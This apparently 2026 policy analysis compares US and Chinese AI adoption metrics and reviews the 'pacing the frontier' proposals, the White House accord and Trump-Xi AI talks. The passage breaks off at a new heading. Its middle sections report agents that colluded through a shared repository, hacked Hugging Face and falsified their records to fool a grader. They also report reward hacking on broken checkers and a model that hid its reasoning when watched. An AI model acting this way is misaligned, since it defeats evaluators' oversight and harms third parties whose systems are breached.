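The American rank is less informative than the percentage because the countries ranked near it are almost level. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 1.2 percentage points separate 19th place from 24th. The United States would have ranked 19th that quarter with one more percentage point and 24th with half a point less.

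Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 as users if they used a generative AI product during the period. It starts with anonymous records from its own products, then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Someone who visits one of the 19 tracked tools once counts the same as someone who uses it every day, according to Forsal.pl (*AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*). Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), who designed the method, acknowledge in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that relying on Microsoft's records alone may bias the results.

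The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft's records come mainly from Windows computers and from products such as Bing and Copilot, and only partly capture Apple devices. Apple is unusually popular in the United States, so Microsoft may be undercounting American users. A survey cited by Stanford HAI found that 56% of American adults used generative AI by early 2026, far above Microsoft's figure. If 56% were right and Microsoft's estimates for other countries were accurate, the United States would have ranked third that quarter. But similar surveys might raise other countries' figures too, so the American rank could stay about the same.

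The Chinese figure is much less certain. Microsoft put China at 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026 but lacked consolidated data for the country, according to The Straits Times. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also reports greater uncertainty for parts of China. The official Chinese figure is much higher. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users in June 2025, about 36.5% of the whole population, which would put China level with or ahead of the United States on Microsoft's measure.

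Even if Microsoft is right about both countries, China has more users than the United States. Microsoft's percentages would mean about 159 million users in China (16.4% of roughly 970 million working-age people) and about 69 million in the United States (31.3% of roughly 220 million). A government that wants most of its citizens to use AI should look at the share, while a company deciding where to find customers may care more about the total.

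A national share also hides differences within a country. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* breaks American use down by state and county. These local figures are more useful to a government that wants AI to reach small firms in Iowa as well as software companies in California.

### Firms and depth of use

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, reported by Stanford HAI, 90% of respondents in North America and 88% in Greater China said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. The share had risen in a year by eight percentage points in North America and 13 in Greater China. Neither figure describes the United States or mainland China alone, because North America includes other countries and Greater China includes Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau.

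These shares are high partly because even limited use of AI counts. A bank with 40,000 employees qualifies if its marketing department uses AI to write emails. The answers are also self-reported, and Stanford HAI advises readers to treat them as a rough guide.

Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose a town has one hospital with 2,000 employees and 99 shops with five employees each. If only the hospital uses AI, 1% of the town's employers use it, but 80% of its workers are employed by one that does. A government that wants small businesses to adopt AI should use the share of employers.

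Questions about AI agents come closer to measuring depth. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents to the same McKinsey survey reported using agents at scale. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two-thirds or more said their organisation did not use them at all. Among technology companies, however, 24% were using agents at scale in software engineering. These figures combine all countries, so they can't show whether American or Chinese firms use AI more deeply.

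Anthropic measures how heavily each country uses Claude by dividing the country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of the working-age population and 6% of Claude use would score 3. The index captures repeated use, which Microsoft's count of users misses. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index cannot compare the two main competitors.

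### Whose open-weight models people use

If the United States wants the world to build on American technology, it also needs to know whose AI people are using. That is especially hard to measure for open-weight models, because a firm can run one on its own computers without telling the developer.

Analysts often measure adoption by counting downloads. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated in late 2025 that Chinese developers' models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, and American developers' models just under 16%. The difference is small, and downloads are a poor measure of how much people use a model.

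Stanford HAI reports that American open-source AI projects also attract the most engagement on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 30 million stars. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, and many of the projects are software tools rather than models. The count therefore shows what programmers find interesting, which may differ from what a factory in Jakarta uses every day.

Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* finds that DeepSeek, which offers an open-weight model and a free chatbot, has its strongest adoption in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Leading American developers do not officially offer their services in these countries, so DeepSeek's success there may owe as much to a lack of competition as to its quality. Its growth in Africa is better evidence that a free Chinese product can attract people who have other choices, although partnerships with companies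 such as Huawei have helped to promote DeepSeek.

Microsoft's method probably misses much of the use of open-weight models. If a hospital runs DeepSeek on its own server, its doctors never visit DeepSeek's website, so a count of visits to AI tools leaves them out. Microsoft will miss more users if more foreign customers move from chatbots to models on their own machines.

### Revenue, investment and infrastructure

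Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI. OpenAI reportedly took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, while the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for the same year. Both companies have grown a great deal since, so these figures don't show the current gap between them. They also leave out every other AI company in the two countries.

The revenue comparison leaves out much of the value of free models. A Chinese developer may earn nothing directly from a free model that thousands of firms use. If the developer's parent company sells those firms cloud computing, the income may appear in the parent's accounts instead. China's official figure for its core AI industries covers far more than sales by model developers, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's revenue.

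People sometimes use investment as a substitute for market share, although investment is a cost and may never produce revenue. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. China's figure excludes government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that would be about $8 billion a year, and adding $8 billion to China's 2025 total would reduce the ratio to about 14 to 1. If the funds spent most of the money in recent years, the ratio would fall further.

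The simplest way to measure a country's share of the world's AI infrastructure is to count its data centres. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But in this count, a few rooms of ordinary servers and a campus with 100,000 advanced chips are each one data centre.

Epoch AI compared computing power instead. In 2025 it found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China about 15%, though it estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. With a 75% share, the United States would narrowly miss David Sacks's 80% test. It would probably pass if officials counted chips by designer rather than location.

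### From use to benefit

None of these indicators measures whether AI makes a country better off. *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports Microsoft's own warning that a high share of users does not mean AI is raising productivity or economic growth. People also use AI for different purposes. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that users in richer countries mostly look for information and recommendations, while learning new skills is a prominent use in poorer ones.

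The best evidence of benefit comes from studies of particular tasks. Stanford HAI cites studies that found productivity gains of 14 to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, and a 50% gain in marketing output. Gains were smaller in tasks requiring deeper reasoning, and some evidence suggests that relying heavily on AI slows people's learning. Stanford HAI calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed".

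Large gains in some tasks can have little effect on the economy. If customer support makes up 2% of a country's work and AI raises output there by 15%, total output rises by only about 0.3%. Even that assumes that companies use the time they save. If a company's support staff answer every question by four o'clock and have nothing else to do until five, customers get faster answers but the company produces nothing more.

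Firms' own reports also suggest that use comes before financial benefit. In McKinsey's survey, 64% of respondents whose organisations regularly used AI thought it had improved innovation, but only 36% thought it had improved profitability. How a firm organises its work may explain part of the difference. In a Microsoft survey of 20,000 workers who use AI, reported by Világgazdaság, AI's perceived impact was more than twice as strongly associated with company culture, support from managers and similar factors as with workers' own attitudes and behaviour.

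Counts of output can mislead when AI makes the output easy to produce. Microsoft calls software development the clearest sign of AI's near-term economic impact and reports that code uploads to GitHub rose 78% in a year. Contributions involving AI coding agents grew from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. But an agent can produce thousands of lines of code that nobody needs. The number of people who use the resulting software, or the time it saves them, would be a more useful measure.

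Many of AI's benefits don't appear in sales figures because people use it for free. To estimate these benefits, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. The average was $125 per user in early 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, that gives about $172 billion a year. The median was only $11.40, so a minority who value AI very highly account for most of the total.

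That estimate, reported by Stanford HAI, is far larger than American generative AI revenue. The economist William Nordhaus similarly found that the inventors of earlier technologies captured only about 3% of the total benefit to society. A country that uses foreign AI well could therefore gain a great deal while earning little from selling its own.

Output per worker is the indicator to watch for a government that wants higher living standards, comparing industries and firms that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't. At present, this comparison would show more about individual workplaces than about whether the United States or China has gained more from AI.

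### Turning indicators into one rank

Composite indexes combine many indicators into one score. Stanford HAI publishes the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, and the British news company Tortoise Media created the Global AI Index. In 2024 both ranked the United States first and China second.

To build such an index, analysts first normalise the indicators, which means putting them on a common scale, often 0 to 100, because dollars of investment can't sensibly be added to a percentage of adults. They then multiply each score by a weight that represents its importance and add the results.

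Suppose an index uses only capability and adoption. Country A scores 100 on capability and 60 on adoption, while Country B scores 95 and 80. If capability has a weight of *w*, adoption has the remaining 1 − *w*, so:

- A's total is 100*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 40*w*.
- B's total is 95*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 + 15*w*.

The totals are equal when 25*w* = 20, so the countries tie when *w* is 0.8.

| Weight on capability | Country A | Country B | Winner |
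|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 87.5 | B |
| 0.8 | 92 | 92 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 96 | 93.5 | A |

A wins at any weight above 0.8 and B at any weight below it. Better data could make the four scores more accurate, but no data can determine the right weight, because choosing a weight means setting a goal by deciding how much to value capability compared with adoption.

The United States and China would probably choose different weights. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American strategy as a bet that frontier capability will bring a lasting advantage, and the Chinese strategy as a bet on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. A supporter of the American strategy could defend a weight of 0.9 and a supporter of the Chinese strategy a weight of 0.5, and each would find that their preferred strategy was winning. Stanford HAI's tool at least lets visitors change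 the weights and see how the ranking changes.

Normalising can also change the winner. Suppose the adoption scores in the example are percentages of the level in Country C, which has the most adoption. If C leaves the index, B becomes the leader in adoption and its score rises from 80 to 100, while A's rises from 60 to 75, even though neither country's use of AI has changed. With a weight of 0.82 on capability, A wins by 92.8 to 92.3 before C leaves, but B wins by 95.9 to 95.5 afterwards.

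Adding the scores lets a strength in one area hide a serious weakness in another. With weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on adoption, a country that scores 100 on capability and 20 on adoption gets 84, more than a country that scores 80 on both. A government that has set a minimum for each goal would need to check the separate scores.

Leaving out an indicator gives it a weight of zero. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring national power in AI by a country's computing power and number of frontier models. It leaves out adoption, so a country could score highly even if none of its schools or hospitals used AI. These measures may suit the paper's focus on national security, but they would be a bad scorecard for a government that wanted better hospitals.

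Clancy and Naugle also propose measuring AI sovereignty partly by the share of a country's computing power that it controls itself. A country with ten units of compute, four of its own and six rented from abroad, would score 40% on this measure. If the foreign suppliers cut it off, its score would rise to 100%, even though it had lost more than half its compute. They call their measures notional, and their separate measure of power would show the loss, but a reader who looked only at the sovereignty score would think the country had done well.

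Publishing separate rankings avoids some of these problems. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indices for the frontier, infrastructure and diffusion. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* notes that the United States leads in frontier models and infrastructure but trails much smaller countries in adoption. A single overall rank would hide that difference, which is probably the most useful thing for an American official to know.

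### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. This is now known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a ministry finds that its most productive offices use AI the most, so it sets a target for 90% of all clerks to use AI each month. Managers who fear missing the target tell every clerk to open a chatbot once. By Microsoft's definition they are all users, but their work has not changed. The link between use and productivity held only while clerks used AI because it helped them.

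The Chinese government wanted more innovation and used patents as one measure of it. Its five-year plan for 2011 to 2015 set a target of 3.3 invention patents for every 10,000 people, and the next plan raised the target to 12. Local governments paid companies, universities and individuals to file patents, which gave them a reason to apply even when an invention had little value.

In *Patent statistics* (2015), the economists Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated that the subsidies had increased patent counts by more than 30%. They also found signs that subsidised patents had narrower claims, so each one covered less. Patent counts still rose with research spending, so they were of some use as a measure of innovation, but part of their increase came from the subsidies.

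In 2021 China's patent office ordered local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by June 2021 and to end all subsidies for patent grants by 2025. The new five-year plan replaced the old target with one for "high-value" patents. A patent can qualify if, for example, its owner has kept it in force for more than ten years, which costs money and is harder to fake. But it can also qualify by belonging to a strategic industry, so companies now have a reason to describe ordinary inventions as strategic.

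This problem also affects comparisons in AI. Stanford HAI finds that China leads in AI patent output, while the United States has more high-impact patents. An index that counted all patents equally would reward China for quantity, including any patents filed mainly because officials wanted a larger number. China's targets for the spread of AI devices and agents could cause a similar problem if manufacturers meet them by installing assistants that nobody uses.

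Some people would set targets for outcomes instead. The Cipher Brief opinion article *America's Moonshot Moment in AI* suggests that the United States should use AI to create a million skilled manufacturing jobs in five years, cut average commuting times by 30% and eliminate waits in emergency rooms. These goals are closer to what citizens want than a count of chatbot users. But commuting times also fall in a recession, when fewer people travel to work, and a hospital can empty its waiting room by keeping patients in ambulances outside. A government that adopted these targets would still have to check that patients were treated sooner and that AI was the reason.

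## From racing to pacing: the proposals and what governments did

In the summer of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies began to argue for pacing, or deliberately advancing frontier capabilities more slowly than possible. The American and Chinese governments did not adopt that aim. They agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, but neither step limits how fast anyone may improve a model.

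### Agents that left their tests

In July, OpenAI tested an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI's agents began to communicate through a software repository that their test environments shared, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. They worked together to hack Hugging Face, then altered the records of their actions to trick the automated grader. On 26 August, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the attack. Hugging Face was the victim, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls the incident a joint project of the two companies.

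Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies' systems. Amodei described these incidents as less severe and blamed them partly on poor filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A training environment is a practice task with an automatic score. If a coding exercise has a faulty checker that passes any program containing the word "done", a model trained on it learns to cheat by including that word instead of solving the exercise.

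### The staff letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that AI could make the future much better but that this was not guaranteed, and that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously (list saved in akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Those who signed that day included Amodei and two of his co-founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter soon afterward.

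The employees asked only for the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Someone who thought development should continue at full speed could have signed the letter, and endorsing it committed the companies to very little.

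### Amodei's three steps

Less than seven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown for two reasons. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

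People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. He believes that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two, and using that time for alignment research, would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Companies would keep training models during that time.

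His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Infobae reports that they would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
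2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so he wants the US government to grant a waiver. He considers regulation of all American frontier companies more effective, since it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to SALT, the talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

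Amodei also insists on keeping a lead over autocracies. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, he writes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, because projects linked to the Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. If those risks did not end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. To protect their lead, he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better defences against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The American lead in general ability was about six to eight months that summer, shorter than the year or two he wants for alignment, so his plan needs either a longer lead or some Chinese restraint.

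Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic and OpenAI firmly committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders monitor the companies without requiring them to slow down.

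### Ways to slow down, and what each would slow

Pacing applies to building stronger models. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies could stop building them tomorrow and people would still have the AI they use now. The table compares four forms pacing could take.

| Form of pacing | What it slows | How a company could get round it | What an inspector would have to see |
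|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | Customers' access to a finished model | Use the model internally | The release date |
| Safety check before training or internal use | The start of work on or with a new model | Describe a large training run as a small experiment | Training plans and logs |
| Cap on research compute | The number and size of experiments | Record research as customer service | What each chip is doing |
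| Limit on automated AI research | AI's contribution to its own improvement | Approve the AI's decisions without reading them | How the laboratory makes decisions |

A delay before release is the simplest to enforce, but by itself it doesn't slow the development of capabilities. Suppose a laboratory uses each model to help build the next. If the law makes it wait four months before each release, customers get the model later, but the laboratory's researchers can use it as soon as it is finished, so they start on the next one just as early. They might work faster, because chips that would have served customers are free for experiments.

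Delaying a release still gives software companies time to fix flaws before criminals get the model. Followers can't distil the model until then, because nobody outside the laboratory can query it. If the delay also cut the developer's revenue enough, the developer might have to buy fewer chips. But a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that carried it out was unreleased.

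Amodei addressed this gap on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. According to a hostile summary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

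A cap on research compute would slow the laboratory directly, but less than proportionally. Under Parrack's rough square-root rule, a laboratory that halved its research compute would still work at about 70% of its former speed. Better algorithms would let it do more with its remaining chips, so officials would have to keep tightening the cap to hold progress steady.

A limit on automated research slows the research by keeping people in the process, since the rest has to wait for the work they do. The rule has to specify what that work is. If an AI agent proposes 400 experiments a day and one researcher approves them all in a morning, a person has formally made every decision, but the research has not slowed.

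The more a rule slows capabilities, the harder it tends to be to verify. The New Indian Express contrasts Amodei's speed limit with SALT, which capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper also recalls the 1963 test-ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this problem in California. An agreement with China would need something similar in Hangzhou, and probably Chinese inspectors in American laboratories too.

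### What the companies did on their own

Both leading American companies paused some work. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted development of some of its most advanced models in August and called this "pacing". Rodriguez explains that OpenAI had found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking, so it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests.

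Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez attributes such decisions to competition, because a company that holds back for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

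Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is an unusually concrete claim, but six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the minimum he said the industry needed. Some of the delay would also disappear if the company used its chips in the meantime for experiments that made the eventual training more efficient. Siegler mentions less noble reasons for companies to pause, such as runaway spending or a shortage of compute, and it is impossible to tell from a pause alone which reason applied.

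Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither they nor OpenAI's evaluators have the full access that employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If so, the evaluators may be unable to check whether companies are keeping to a limit on research, since companies most want to hide the details of their research.

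### The White House accord

Trump rejected the idea of slowing down within days of Amodei's essay. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies accepted four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
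- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

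Amodei welcomed the accord as similar to his first step. The accord contains nothing like his second step, since a company could have all four layers in place and still double the speed of its research. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On the same day, Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allowed. The administration had not yet decided what the new term covered, and it gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition.

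### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September, Trump had ruled out negotiating limits. He posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Bessent had announced a US-China AI Dialogue and proposed that the two countries notify each other of threats.

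The two leaders agreed on the alert system at that summit. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If, for example, a swarm of American agents broke into a hospital in Chengdu, Chinese officials could use the system to ask at once whether Washington had ordered the attack. The system would help only if someone with authority answered, and it does not slow the development of such agents.

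Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The day before, Xi had called on the region's economies to deepen coordination on AI (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). On the 19th, Trump told the other leaders in a speech that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

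He sounded more flexible in interviews. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a president can oppose robust rules and support minimal ones. But without a definition, he can call any rule minimal or robust as he chooses, and nobody could show that either country had broken the agreement.

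The public evidence for an agreement on guardrails is Trump's own account. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting mentions a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The White House had not published a summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

The reported understanding on military decisions has a similar weakness. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* come from different news agencies, but both rely on a CNBC interview that Bessent gave on 20 November. The Chinese state account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm it, because in it Xi asked the two countries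 to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control but didn't mention weapons.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single lorry by itself would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. He treated the understanding as separate from the contest over AI, in which he said "We must stay ahead."

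Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Trump administration was therefore protecting the American lead partly as Amodei wanted, while rejecting the slowdown that the lead was supposed to make safe. His essay may have had little influence on the chip decision, since a scandal at Nvidia had already strengthened supporters of tighter controls.

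Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and may be more receptive to Amodei's proposals for legislation, though Trump could still veto them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Does pacing serve the companies that propose it?

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative argues that the result would be a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Open-weight developers have reason to be suspicious too. In July other companies signed a letter supporting open models. Willison points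 out that Anthropic did not, although it says it has never advocated banning them.

Amodei could be right about the danger despite his interest in the outcome. Whether pacing helped Anthropic would depend on who set the limits. If four leading companies agreed in private to launch one model a year, each could charge for its old model longer. If Congress capped research compute only for companies with more than 100,000 advanced chips, the cap would restrict Anthropic but not a start-up with 2,000. The critics therefore have a strong case against letting companies set the pace under an antitrust waiver, but a weaker one against legislated limits on the largest companies.

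Their concern also applies to the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that could lose that much money has a reason to be lenient, even if it has the right to publish its findings, so it would be better for a public body to pay it.

### Does Amodei keep the race he wants slowed?

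Amodei asks American companies to slow down and Washington to widen the country's lead over China, and his critics think the second request undermines the first. Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. Amodei has a partial defense, because he mentions both possibilities and thinks either would be dangerous. Bauschard also argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and this objection is harder to answer.

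The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race, from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its four inputs are the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both countries pause, both race, both would rather pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it, which the researchers call Subversion. They find that Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

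As a simplified example, suppose Chinese officials think that racing offers equal chances of a prize worth 100 and a disaster worth −50. The gamble is worth 25 on average, so China races. If the officials come to believe that the disaster would be worth −150, the gamble is worth −25 and China stops racing, even if it has plenty of chips.

Chip controls could still gain time while the follower decided. But evidence about incidents is what might change Beijing's estimate. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with China. The alert channel could carry such evidence if the two governments used it for more than emergencies. Amodei's approach has had a poor reception so far. China's state-run Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

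Some safety advocates make a similar complaint about Anthropic. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, and he says this works best when Anthropic leads. He also admits that it works to some extent when Anthropic is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, thinks the benefit of leading doesn't justify that acceleration.

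### Would pacing hand China the lead?

Bessent believes the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On that view, any slowdown weakens the defence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replied to an earlier version of this objection, arguing that the effect of safety rules is so small compared with the American advantage in compute that it might not even be negative. That argument is more plausible for audits and tests than for a speed limit on research, which is meant to slow work down.

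Amodei accepts much of Bessent's premise. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he would not let American companies slow down so much that they fall behind. He and Bessent disagree mainly about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

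## Working out how much lead a slowdown would cost

A country that slows down loses its lead only as fast as its rival gains on it. The sum is short:

new lead = old lead + (leader's speed − follower's speed) × months

Speed 1 is the current pace of progress at the frontier. The lead is measured in months of progress at that pace, so a seven-month lead is the amount of progress the frontier now makes in seven months.

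Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, its average lead since 2023, and runs at half speed for a year. If China continues at full speed, the new lead is 7 + (0.5 − 1) × 12, or one month. If China slows to three-quarters speed, the lead is four months. These speeds are assumptions, because no leading country has yet slowed down long enough to measure how its rival responded. The table also varies the starting lead, using four and 14 months, the shortest and longest that Epoch AI found, and nine months, the average plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models.

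| Lead at the start | China at speed 1 | China at 0.75 | China at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 14 months | 8 | 11 | 14 |

Officials should track the lead in index points during a slowdown, because the usual measure would mislead them. Analysts usually count back to the day when the leader first matched the follower's current score. In the case where China runs at 0.75, its best model at the end of the year would match what the United States had eight months earlier, because the United States had moved slowly since then. The published lead would have risen from seven months to eight, even though the capability gap had shrunk by almost half. On Epoch's index, at 14 points a year, that gap would have gone from about 8 points to fewer than 5. scaling01's forward-looking gap, the time China needs to reach today's American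 level, would be a little over five months.

Running at half speed for a year delays American models by six months. If China doesn't slow down too, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. A seven-month lead therefore allows at most seven months of delay, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants.

### What China would lose if America slowed down

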